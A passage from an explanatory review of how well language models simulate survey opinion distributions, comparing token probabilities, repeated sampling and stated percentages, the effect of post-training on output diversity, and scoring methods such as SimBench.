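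**Differences between groups.** Grief-Albert and colleagues also computed the TVD between each pair of the six groups, for people and for each model. They checked whether the pairs that differed most among people also differed most in the model's answers. The rank correlations were 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models. The 32B base and post-trained models had almost equal correlations, at 0.61 and 0.59. The 15 pairs come from only six groups, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent pairs would.

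Base and post-trained models differed more clearly in the size of the differences they produced between groups. Base models shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Narrow output can cause this exaggeration by itself. If 60% of one group and 40% of another say "yes", the TVD between them is 0.20, but a model that always gives each group's most common answer raises it to 1.

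Some of the shrinkage in base models could come from the judge. The judge and the human annotator disagreed on 19% of the replies that both assigned to an option. Random errors at that rate would shrink every difference between groups to 75% of its true size. The judge also classified 13% to 21% of the base models' replies as unusable.

The study covers one topic, on which Americans divide strongly by party, and compares answers from 2019 with those of models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025. Base and post-trained models received different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Base models also did better in a check with first-token probabilities, which covered Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Companies don't release the base versions of their most capable models, so outsiders can't test whether the same trade-off holds for those models.

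### How post-training narrows the output

Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. Even so, two replies from the same post-trained model shared 8 to 14 times as many of their word pairs as two replies from its base version. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is still 100 times as likely at 1.5. In free text, extra randomness can also change the wording without changing the opinion.

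They suggest that post-training teaches a model to speak as a single "Assistant" character, so a model prompted to answer as a Republican gives the Assistant's impression of one. They acknowledge that post-training may simply reduce randomness, and their results fit either explanation.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) traced when the narrowing happens across the three stages of post-training that turned Llama 3.1 70B into Tulu 3. The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey, covering 12 countries. The standard deviation of the base model's answers was 1.22 times that of people's answers. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, the ratio was 0.59, and it stayed at about 0.6 through the later stages. The share of individual answers that the model predicted correctly rose by only 0.9 percentage points.

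The base model spread its answers too widely for all countries alike. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratio was 0.81 for five Western countries and 0.43 for the other seven. These answers were decoded greedily, but sampling at a temperature of 1 did not change the Wasserstein distance for two models that Ziaei trained further on the survey.

Jang and colleagues found a more gradual loss in OLMo-2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. Its average TVD from their simple targets rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after training on preferences between replies and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone doesn't seem to cause the loss. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on computer code scored 0.17, close to the base model's 0.20, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.54.

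The training data may matter as much as the method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much replies from Olmo-3 7B varied in meaning across 15 tasks, such as summaries and stories. The version fine-tuned on the reasoning of two other models lost 62% of its variety during fine-tuning. The version fine-tuned on data from more sources lost 38%, and preference training took away another 23%. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%. On a story-writing task, the reasoning version's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more alike, so varied wording is poor evidence of varied content.

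Base models can also give too narrow a range of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measured how often two answers from the same model match and compared that with the rate for two people's answers. In surveys, the typical rate for three of its four base models was 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. On the traffic question, two residents chosen at random give the same answer 30% of the time, so two answers from a model in that range would match 48% to 87% of the time.

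## Are stated percentages a better reading?

A model that gives the same answer in all 50 calls can often still state percentages split among several answers when prompted for them. One reply gives a whole distribution, and the method works on any chat model, including those whose makers don't release token probabilities. For post-trained models, stated percentages usually come closer to survey results than token probabilities or repeated sampling do. But a model that describes a town's opinions well may still give everyone in the town the same answer, so researchers must decide what the score should measure.

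### From a prompt to a distribution

The prompt contains the question, its lettered options, usually the name of a group, and an instruction to give a percentage for each option in a fixed format. *SimBench* uses the wording "Estimate what percentage of your group would choose each option." For the Sunday traffic question, a reply might be "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". A short program extracts the four numbers and divides them by 100. The TVD between this reply and the residents' answers is 0.25.

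Some replies don't follow the format. Meister and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B wrote usable percentages 97% of the time, but the smaller Llama-3-8B did so only 40% of the time, and one coding model never did. Gong and colleagues avoided the problem with an OpenAI setting that forces the reply into a list of numbers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which uses both single answers and percentages, the software labels every reply it can't read as "invalid/refused", so a reader can't tell whether a model declined to answer or made a formatting mistake, such as leaving out a bracket.

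The percentages may also not add up to 100. Suppose a model answers the traffic question with 40, 30, 25 and 10, which add up to 105. Dividing each number by 105 gives 38.1%, 28.6%, 23.8% and 9.5%, a TVD of 0.038 from the residents. Putting the raw numbers into the TVD formula would give 0.025, which is too low because the formula assumes that both sets of shares have the same total. Rescaling is reasonable when the total is 105. If the total is 60 or 180, the model may have left out an option or rated each option separately, so it is safer to discard such replies and report how many were discarded.

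### Three readouts on the same questions

Liu and colleagues review earlier research that found stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities on questions with right answers. Meister and colleagues, in a study released as a preprint in 2024 and published in April 2025, examined whether something similar holds for opinions.

The first test used a biased coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip, so a well-calibrated model would give the token "H" that probability. The token probabilities were far off, but when the model instead wrote the percentages or a list of 30 flips, the results were much closer to the probability in the prompt. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the prompt contained the answer. GPT-4's probability of heads also changed from one position in the list to the next, so the list wasn't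 30 independent flips of the same coin.

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, and Meta's Llama 3 70B. It compared token probabilities, a single reply listing 30 simulated answers, and stated percentages. Anthropic didn't provide token probabilities, so the comparison for its two models covers only the list and the percentages.

The questions came from three datasets:

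- **OpinionQA:** 100 contentious questions, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people.
- **GlobalOpinionQA:** 100 questions on which countries disagree strongly. On whether drinking alcohol is morally unacceptable, for example, 95% of people in Pakistan said yes, compared with 6% in Japan.
- **NYT Book Opinions:** a new dataset about taste instead of politics. 346 people read summaries of books that *The New York Times* had ranked among the best of the past two decades, and rated how likely they were to read each one on a four-point scale. There were 235 books, with about 18 ratings per book from each of four groups (Democrats, Republicans, men and women).

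The table gives the average TVD from people's answers across the three datasets. Every prompt named a group, and half also showed the group's real answers to five similar questions.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30-answer list | Token probabilities | Token probabilities after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
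| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

Stated percentages were the closest to people's answers for every model. Raw token probabilities did worse than the uniform baseline, partly because they put nearly all the probability on one or two answers. Temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities, brought GPT-4's result close to the one from its 30-answer list. But the researchers chose the amount of scaling that gave the smallest distance from the human answers, so the distance of 0.273 is a best case that researchers couldn't count on for a new survey.

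The averages hide large differences between the datasets. These are the TVDs of the stated percentages from the two best models:

| Dataset | Uniform baseline | GPT-4, group named | GPT-4, with five examples | Opus, group named | Opus, with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.381 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.238 | 0.146 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.486 | 0.319 | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.208 |
| NYT Book Opinions | 0.223 | 0.248 | 0.208 | 0.285 | 0.207 |

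On the political questions, both models were far better than the uniform baseline. On the books, no combination of model and readout beat it when the prompt only named the group. With five examples, the best combination beat it by only 0.016. Some of the remaining distance is sampling noise, because 18 ratings give only a rough idea of a group's taste.

The paper also reports 0.712 for a baseline that puts all the probability on people's most common answer. This figure can't be right as described. The uniform baseline scores 0.223 on the book ratings, which have four options, so the shares above 25% must exceed it by a combined 22.3 percentage points on average. At most three options can be above 25%, so the most common rating must average at least 32%. Putting all the probability on that rating could then score no more than 0.68 on the books, but the paper gives 0.70.

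### How well do people guess?

Crowd workers did the same task for OpinionQA and the books, writing down percentages for a named group. Their TVD from the survey results was 0.250. On the same two datasets, the models' stated percentages had a TVD of 0.204 for GPT-4, 0.219 for Opus, 0.225 for Llama, 0.235 for Haiku and 0.259 for GPT-3.5. The uniform baseline averaged 0.302.

The human figure of 0.250 is probably the error of several people's guesses averaged together for each question. If so, a person guessing alone would have done worse. The paper also reports separate errors for people who belonged to the group and people who didn't, which average about 0.28 and don't differ significantly.

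Meister and colleagues don't find the comparison encouraging. Earlier research had shown that Americans are bad at guessing what the opposing party believes, so doing slightly better than they do is weak evidence that a model could replace a survey.

### Describing a distribution and simulating it

Meister and colleagues call the difference between the 30-answer list and the stated percentages the "knowledge-to-simulation gap":

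$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{average TVD of the 30-answer list}}{\text{average TVD of the stated percentages}} - 1$$

Claude 3 Opus's simulated answers were about 44% further from people than its description of them was (0.325 versus 0.226). The gap was 35% for Llama, 21% for both GPT-4 and Haiku, and 9% for GPT-3.5.

A small gap can reflect poor stated percentages. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap mainly because its stated percentages were the worst of the five. The list is also a lenient test of simulation, because the model can balance its answers as it writes them. If GPT-4's token probabilities replaced the list in the formula, its gap would be 0.550/0.229 − 1, or 140%. But a list of only 30 answers has some sampling error, which makes the gap look larger.

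The paper suggests simulating respondents by asking the model for percentages and then using an ordinary random number generator to draw answers from them. This avoids the model's difficulty with randomness, but the draws can only be as accurate as the percentages.

The five models in the study are all old now, but later work mostly supports its findings, including the 2026 comparisons by Gong and colleagues and by Grief-Albert and colleagues. In *SimBench*, stated percentages did better than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model.

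The pattern extends beyond opinion surveys. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B where people flying from Indianapolis would go. The model named only 2 destinations in 300 separate calls, but a single stated distribution covered 35. The stated distribution was more varied, though this doesn't show that its percentages were right. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which covers nine tasks from behavioural science, found that stated distributions tend to be more accurate than simulated ones for general-purpose models. The main exception was models built to predict human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on simulated distributions and last on stated ones.

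Gong and colleagues found another exception in groups whose members nearly all agree. Suppose 97% of a group answers "yes". A model that always answers "yes" is off by 0.03, while one that states 85% is off by 0.12. GPT-4o-mini's percentages were often too spread out for such groups, so its repeated single answers were closer to the group's actual answers.

### What the percentages describe

Suppose a model writes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for the town, but answers "somewhat support" whenever a resident asks it the traffic question. Its TVD is 0 when measured by stated percentages and 0.70 when measured by repeated sampling, and both measurements are correct.

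The argument for stated percentages is that many researchers only want a good estimate of what people think. A company testing a questionnaire doesn't care how the model itself would answer. Token probabilities also don't directly measure a model's views, since they depend on the order of the options and on how the model tends to start a reply. Meister and colleagues conclude that studies based on token probabilities have underestimated how well models can represent groups.

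The argument against stated percentages is that estimating people's opinions well is different from having an opinion. People who use a chatbot mostly see its answers, which can all favour one side even when its stated percentages are accurate. In the coin test, a model that gives "H" a probability of 95% when the prompt specified 60% will write "H" about 95% of the time, so the token probability is a good prediction of the model's output even though it is a bad estimate of the coin.

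| Readout | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely is the model to begin its reply with each answer's letter? |
| Repeated sampling | How often will people who send this prompt get each answer? |
| Stated percentages for a named group | What does the model estimate that this group would answer? |
| Stated percentages with no group named | Unclear: the estimate could be for the model, one country or people in general |

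The last row matters because some studies treat stated percentages as the model's own opinions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* calls them the model's "opinion distribution" and compares them with each country's survey results. The paper uses this readout because Meister and colleagues had found it the most accurate. But they had tested how accurately it represented named groups, which doesn't show that it best measures a model's default views.

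Stated percentages seem to depend heavily on whom the prompt asks about. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's stated percentages had a TVD of 0.400 from people's answers when the prompt named no group, slightly worse than the uniform baseline, and 0.181 when it named one. Some of this improvement was inevitable, since a single set of percentages can't match both Democrats and Republicans.

Stated percentages are therefore better for forecasting a survey, but they are a poor way to find out which opinions a model gives its users. A paper that uses them should describe the result as an estimate of a group's opinions and specify the group.

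### Where stated percentages go wrong

Stated percentages are often multiples of five, like those in the example reply. Rounding a four-option distribution this way changes it by a TVD of at most about 0.05, which is small compared with the errors in the tables above. Rounding distorts rare answers more, because it can reduce their shares to zero. On the alcohol question, people in Pakistan gave the four options shares of 1%, 95%, 2% and 2%. A model that wrote 0%, 100%, 0% and 0% would have a TVD of only 0.05, but its forward KL would be infinite. Meister and colleagues cite zeros like these as a reason for using TVD.

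A model may have seen a survey's published results during training. Gong and colleagues' survey came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023. They think it unlikely that the data contained results for their particular groups, but can't rule it out. If a model does well because it memorized a poll's results, its score gives little reason to trust its percentages for a new question.

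One way to look for recall is to ask about the same country in two years. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChronoCulture* with 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict the percentages for an older and a newer year, keeping only the questions on which each model had shown some knowledge of the country. Among pairs in which opinion had shifted noticeably, a model's two predictions were both closer to one year's results than to the other's in 80% to 87% of cases. Each prediction was closer to its own year's results in only 9% to 15%. The models often gave identical percentages for both years.

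If the models were reproducing published tables, naming the year should have brought each prediction closer to that year's table. On average it made almost no difference, although naming the older year helped when opinion had changed a lot. Exact recall therefore probably doesn't explain most of the models' accuracy. A general impression of each country, formed from sources of many dates, would fit the results better.

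That causes a different problem, because the impression may be out of date. When the prompt gave no year, the models' percentages were closest to the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that models match recent opinion best, but it averaged over questions and compared only three waves of the World Values Survey. Both results can be true if models match recent opinion best on average but are years behind on many questions. For attitudes to democracy, Saha and colleagues found that models were accurate for both years in 71% of the pairs where opinion was stable, but only 17% of those where it had shifted strongly.

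When the prompt only named the group, models portrayed Democrats as much keener readers than they were. On average across the five models in Meister and colleagues' study, 13% of simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a book and 25% were "very likely", compared with 33% and 12% of real Democrats. Human guessers made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Showing the models five examples of the group's real answers greatly reduced their error, which suggests that they had relied on a stereotype because they lacked knowledge of the group. But researchers can only provide such examples for groups that someone has already surveyed.

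Small changes to the wording of the instructions may not matter much. Gong and colleagues tried asking GPT-4o-mini to justify its percentages, and reminding it that a distribution needn't be symmetric or give every option a share. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.090, and these changes moved it by 0.003 or less. They tested these changes on only one model, so others may be more sensitive.

The language of the prompt can have a larger effect. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, switching the prompt from English to Chinese raised DeepSeek-V3's similarity to people in China from 0.795 to 0.847, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5's similarity to people in Germany hardly changed when the prompt was in German. The prompts in this comparison didn't name a country, so a Chinese prompt may help partly because it indicates which country the percentages should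 describe. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues found no such benefit from translation, but they tested a single model and used token probabilities.

### Using stated probabilities to widen a model's output

*Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 conference submission, uses the same technique to get more varied jokes, stories and dialogue from post-trained models, which tend to produce the same few replies when asked for one at a time. The user asks for several replies with a probability for each, as in "Tell 5 jokes about coffee with their probabilities".

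The paper traces this narrowness to the people who rate replies during post-training. Psychologists have found that people prefer familiar, predictable text, so raters may favour a typical reply over an unusual one that is just as good. The paper represents a reply's rating as its real usefulness plus a bonus for being typical:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the base model's probability of reply *y*, and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Post-training then looks for a model whose replies get high ratings, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The best solution is

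$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several replies are equally useful, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, and only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. When α is positive, γ is greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature to 1/γ. Suppose a base model's answers to the traffic question match the residents' shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and γ is 5. After post-training, the shares would be 79%, 19%, 2% and 0.1%. A slight preference for typical answers can thus concentrate a divided distribution on one answer, even if the raters have no political preference.

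To check that α is positive, the researchers compared 6,874 pairs of replies from a dataset of human ratings. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. But typical text may also be clearer or better organised, so some of this preference could be for quality that the correctness score missed.

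The explanation is also incomplete because it covers only training on human preferences. In Ziaei's study of Tulu 3, nearly all the narrowing happened earlier, when the model was learning from example replies. Raters' preference for typical text may add to this loss of variety.

The method seems to work. On creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for a single reply, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models tended to benefit more. In simulated conversations about donating to charity, it made the models behave more like people, and some did about as well as a model fine-tuned for that task.

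More varied answers don't necessarily have realistic shares. When asked to name a US state, one model listed California with a probability of 0.25, Alaska with 0.17, Maine with 0.15, Vermont with 0.12 and South Dakota with 0.11. This range is useful to someone who wants varied examples, but it would be far off as an estimate of where Americans live.

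## How do entropy and calibration change the score?

A model can rank the answers to a question correctly, from most to least common, and still give the top answer far too much probability. Researchers call a model "calibrated" when its probabilities are the right size, but they use the word in two ways.

On questions with a right answer, calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Opinion questions have no right answer, so calibration has to mean that the model's probabilities match the shares of people who chose each answer.

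A model can be calibrated in the first sense and still be far from people. Suppose half the public gets a trivia question wrong. A model that is 98% sure of the right answer, and is correct 98% of the time when it is that sure, has well-calibrated confidence, but its TVD from the public's answers is 0.48. Similarly, a model may have good reason to be 95% sure that "strongly support" is the town's most common answer on Sunday traffic. If it therefore puts 95% of its probability on that answer, its TVD from the residents is at least 0.55, because only 40% of them chose it.

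Calibration in the second sense can also mislead when researchers pool many questions. Model U assigns 25% to each answer on a four-option question. People's shares for the four answers also average 25%, because they add up to 100%, so U passes a pooled check perfectly. Its distance from people on any one question can still be large.

### Answers that are too sharp

Raising each of the residents' shares to the fourth power and rescaling the results to sum to one gives model E, (0.723, 0.229, 0.045, 0.003). Model E puts all four answers in the right order, but it is farther from the residents than model U, which uses no information about the town. Model E's TVD is 0.323 and its Wasserstein distance is 0.224, compared with 0.200 and 0.167 for model U.

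**Temperature scaling** can repair this kind of error. Like the sampling temperature, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales, but the researcher applies it to the model distribution after the readout:

| T | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | TVD | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (model E) | 0.723 | 0.229 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.323 | 0.224 |
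| 2 | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.133 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.325 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.163 | 0.093 | 0.077 |
| Very high | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.167 |

At *T* = 4, the fourth root cancels the fourth power and recovers the residents' shares exactly. But the researcher can't tell from model E's output that 4 is the right value, because a perfectly calibrated model would produce the same output for a town where 72% of people strongly supported the closure. The researcher has to fit *T* on questions with known human answers, usually by choosing the value with the lowest average distance, and then hope that it suits new questions.

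A single temperature won't suit every question equally. If a model is too sharp on one question and exactly right on another, *T* = 4 corrects the first but distorts the second. If the model already matches the residents, applying *T* = 4 raises the TVD from 0 to 0.145.

Scaling also can't change the order of the answers. Model D, which has the residents' shares in reverse, gets closer to them as *T* rises only because its distribution approaches model U's. Its TVD falls from 0.40 towards 0.20 and can't go lower. That would look like a 50% improvement in a results table, but model D would still have the answers in reverse order. An answer with zero probability stays at zero for every finite *T*, so scaling can't help model C.

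The uniform baseline is the fair comparison for a scaled model, because a high enough *T* brings almost any model's score down to the baseline's. In Meister and colleagues' study, GPT-4's scaled token probabilities beat this baseline but Llama 3 70B's didn't, which suggests that the search for *T* covered a limited range.

### Why flat answers score well

Model U's forward KL, log *m* − H(P), falls as people's answers become more evenly spread, and its TVD behaves in much the same way. Here is how model U scores against four populations, including the town's cyclists:

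| People's answers | Entropy (0 to 1) | KL from U, bits | TVD from U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 (cyclists) | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 (residents) | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

If a researcher selects questions that divide people, models that spread their answers almost evenly across the options will score well. These include base models whose answers become nearly uniform once their bias towards particular option letters is averaged out.

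Flat answers can also come from honest uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether a question is about this town or a neighbouring one whose residents have the opposite views (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40), and thinks the two equally likely. The forecaster can name one town's shares or blend the two. The blend happens to be the uniform distribution. These are the average scores over the two possibilities:

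| Forecast | KL, bits | TVD | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One town's shares | 0.329 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.196 |
| The blend | 0.154 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.201 |

Under KL, the best possible forecast for any number of populations is their blend, weighted by each population's probability. This is because the average KL from the populations to a forecast *Q* equals their average KL to the blend plus the KL from the blend to *Q*, and that last term is zero only when *Q* is the blend.

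The other three measures obey the triangle inequality, so when two populations are equally likely, no forecast has a lower expected distance than giving the shares of either one. If the forecaster is 70% sure that the question is about this town, giving the town's shares has an expected TVD of 0.12, compared with 0.168 for the 70/30 blend. TVD can therefore reward a model for hiding its uncertainty about which population it is describing, whereas KL rewards it for expressing that uncertainty.

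### Scoring against the uniform baseline

One response to all this is to report how much closer a model comes to people than a uniform guess does. *SimBench*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, uses this score:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. On the traffic question, models A and B score 0, E scores −62 and C scores −250.

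Dividing by the baseline makes results from different datasets easier to compare. In Meister and colleagues' study, the uniform baseline had a TVD of 0.223 on the book ratings and 0.486 on the global questions. A model with a TVD of 0.22 on both would barely improve on the baseline for the books, but its distance on the global questions would be less than half the baseline's. An average of raw distances would not show this difference.

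The formula works poorly when people are almost evenly divided. If 52% of people answer "yes", a uniform guess is off by only 0.02. A model that predicts 56% is off by 0.04 and scores −100, although most pollsters would consider that a good prediction. If people split exactly 50/50, the formula divides by zero.

*SimBench* avoids this by dividing by the uniform baseline's average TVD over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.30, the prediction of 56% scores a much more sensible 87. But a score of zero on a single question no longer means "no better than a uniform guess". In the same dataset, a uniform guess scores 93 on the 52% question and −57 on a question where 97% of people agree. It averages zero only over the whole dataset. And if nearly all of a dataset's questions divide people evenly, the average baseline is small and the scores become unstable again.

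A uniform guess is also a very easy baseline to beat in some datasets. The sample OpinionQA question in *SimBench* lists "Refused" as a fifth option. Suppose the traffic question had a "Refused" option that no resident chose. The uniform guess would put 20% on each of the five answers, and its TVD would rise to 0.30. A model that put 0% on "Refused" and 25% on each of the other four would have a TVD of 0.20 and score 33, solely by predicting that no one would refuse.

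### SimBench's results

*SimBench* combines 20 datasets, including OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA, ChaosNLI, large surveys from Africa, Europe and Latin America, personality tests, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries, ratings of jokes, and analogy puzzles in which a model must predict how many people choose each wrong answer. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions about a dataset's whole population. The other has 6,343 pairs of a question and a group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

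The researchers tested 45 models. They read base models by token probabilities and post-trained models by stated percentages.

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Post-trained | 40.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | Post-trained | 34.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Post-trained | 34.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Post-trained | 28.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Post-trained | 16.56 |
| OLMo-2 32B | Base (the best one) | 15.90 |
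| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Post-trained | −0.15 |
| OLMo-2 7B | Post-trained (the worst result) | −21.36 |

Ten of the 45 models scored below zero, so a uniform guess would have been closer to people on average. Only 11 scored above 20. In raw terms, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average TVD of 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the baseline.

The score measures the size of a model's error but not whether its predictions are too flat or too sharp. A score of 40.80 therefore doesn't establish the researchers' claim that the model's predictions are still closer to uniform than to people's answers. If 75% of people answer "yes", a model that predicts 60% and one that predicts 90% are both off by 0.15, and both score 40. The first is closer to uniform than to people, but the second is overconfident and 0.40 from uniform.

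These models are also no longer current, since the newest date from the first half of 2025. The conference version kept the same top score. Applying the formula to Grief-Albert and colleagues' 2026 results gives a rough idea of later progress. Claude Opus 4.6 had a TVD of 0.142 and the uniform baseline 0.271, which gives a score of about 48, but on only 59 economic questions put to Americans.

Scores generally rose by a similar amount with each doubling of model size. Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference. With it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score went from 40.80 to 39.46 and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.77 to 28.99. The researchers guess that step-by-step reasoning makes a model predict more deliberate choices than people make.

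*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), which uses its own 100-point score, also found no benefit from reasoning. But smaller models often did better than larger ones in that study, with GPT-4.1-Mini scoring 61 and GPT-4.1 scoring 50. The trend with model size may therefore depend on the subject.

Models did best on ordinary survey questions about attitudes and worse on choices, including moral ones. Even the best models were often further from people than a uniform guess was on the tests of manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, and on the jokes. The researchers suspect that post-training discourages models from attributing such views to people, though this would hardly explain the results on the jokes.

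Naming a demographic group in the prompt lowered the scores of the five leading models by 1.3 to 4.6 points compared with describing the general population. Across these models, the average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ most, so typical drops are probably smaller.

For the eight models with published results on other tests, *SimBench* scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with scores in competition mathematics. This fits the view that stated percentages measure what a model knows about people, though eight models are too few to conclude much more.

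### Consensus and disagreement

The researchers compared 13 pairs of base and post-trained models on questions sorted by normalised entropy, which measures how evenly people's answers were spread. Post-training raised the score by as much as 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and then became a loss. The traffic question, at 0.92, would fall in the range where post-training lowers the score.

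The way the score is measured accounts for part of this pattern. Most base models scored close to zero overall, which makes them roughly as good as model U, and U's TVD falls from 0.72 to 0.04 from the top to the bottom of the table of four populations above. Any model that replaces U can therefore improve a lot on consensus questions and almost not at all on divided ones. But this doesn't explain the whole pattern, because post-trained models also got worse in absolute terms as people disagreed more. In a regression that controlled for model and dataset, moving from complete agreement to an even split was associated with a 0.10 increase in TVD for post-trained models and a 0.25 decrease for base models.

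The researchers attribute the result to the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining minimises forward KL, while post-training by reinforcement learning effectively minimises a reverse KL, which lets a model concentrate on one highly rated answer. This explains well why a post-trained model's own answers are narrow, but it is less clear why it should apply to the percentages the model writes down, which *SimBench* scored.

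They also tried to separate the good and bad effects of post-training with a **mediation analysis**, which splits an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Here the intermediate variable was the entropy of the model's predictions. The analysis used two regressions, both controlling for model family, dataset and the entropy of people's answers:

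1. Post-training lowered the normalised entropy of the predictions by 0.11.
2. For a given type of model, raising that entropy from 0 to 1 went with a gain of 15.60 points.

Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 1.7 points from narrower predictions. Post-training's remaining effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which the researchers attribute to better understanding of instructions and personas. The net gain was 4.72 points.

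These numbers are hard to attribute to post-training alone, because the readout also changed from token probabilities for the base models to stated percentages for the post-trained ones. That switch probably contributed a lot to the gain of 6.46 points. When the researchers read several post-trained models by token probabilities, many of the scores were far below zero. Had they used token probabilities throughout, post-training might well have shown a net loss. They didn't report stated percentages for base models, so we lack the comparison needed to separate the effect of training from that of readout.

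A different kind of further training can improve a model without removing its advantage on divided questions. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the ordinary post-trained version. The post-trained version did best where people agreed, while Centaur was weaker there and scored higher as disagreement rose. Oddly, Minitaur, the 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur, did better overall, at 14.50.

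### Training on people's answers

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can correct the spread of a model's answers but not their order. Training the whole model on human answer distributions can correct both.

Suh and colleagues trained four models on Pew data with the forward KL loss, then tested them on OpinionQA questions from polls outside the training data. For comparison, a uniform guess had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.178 from people. A fresh random sample of the same respondents had a distance of 0.031, about as close as any prediction could be expected to get.

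| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Fresh sample of respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

On OpinionQA, the best prompt closed 27% of the gap between a uniform guess and a fresh sample, and training closed 57%. Training closed 64% of the gap on the General Social Survey, which comes from NORC rather than Pew, so the model had learned more than Pew's style of question. The three smaller models improved by similar proportions.

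Training on whole countries also works, within limits. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* found that trained models beat prompted ones on countries and questions missing from the training data, though new questions were harder than new countries. According to *Population Fidelity* (2026), that training set has 6,841 distributions from 46 countries and no information about groups within them, so a model trained on it has no direct evidence of how, say, young and old people in one country differ.

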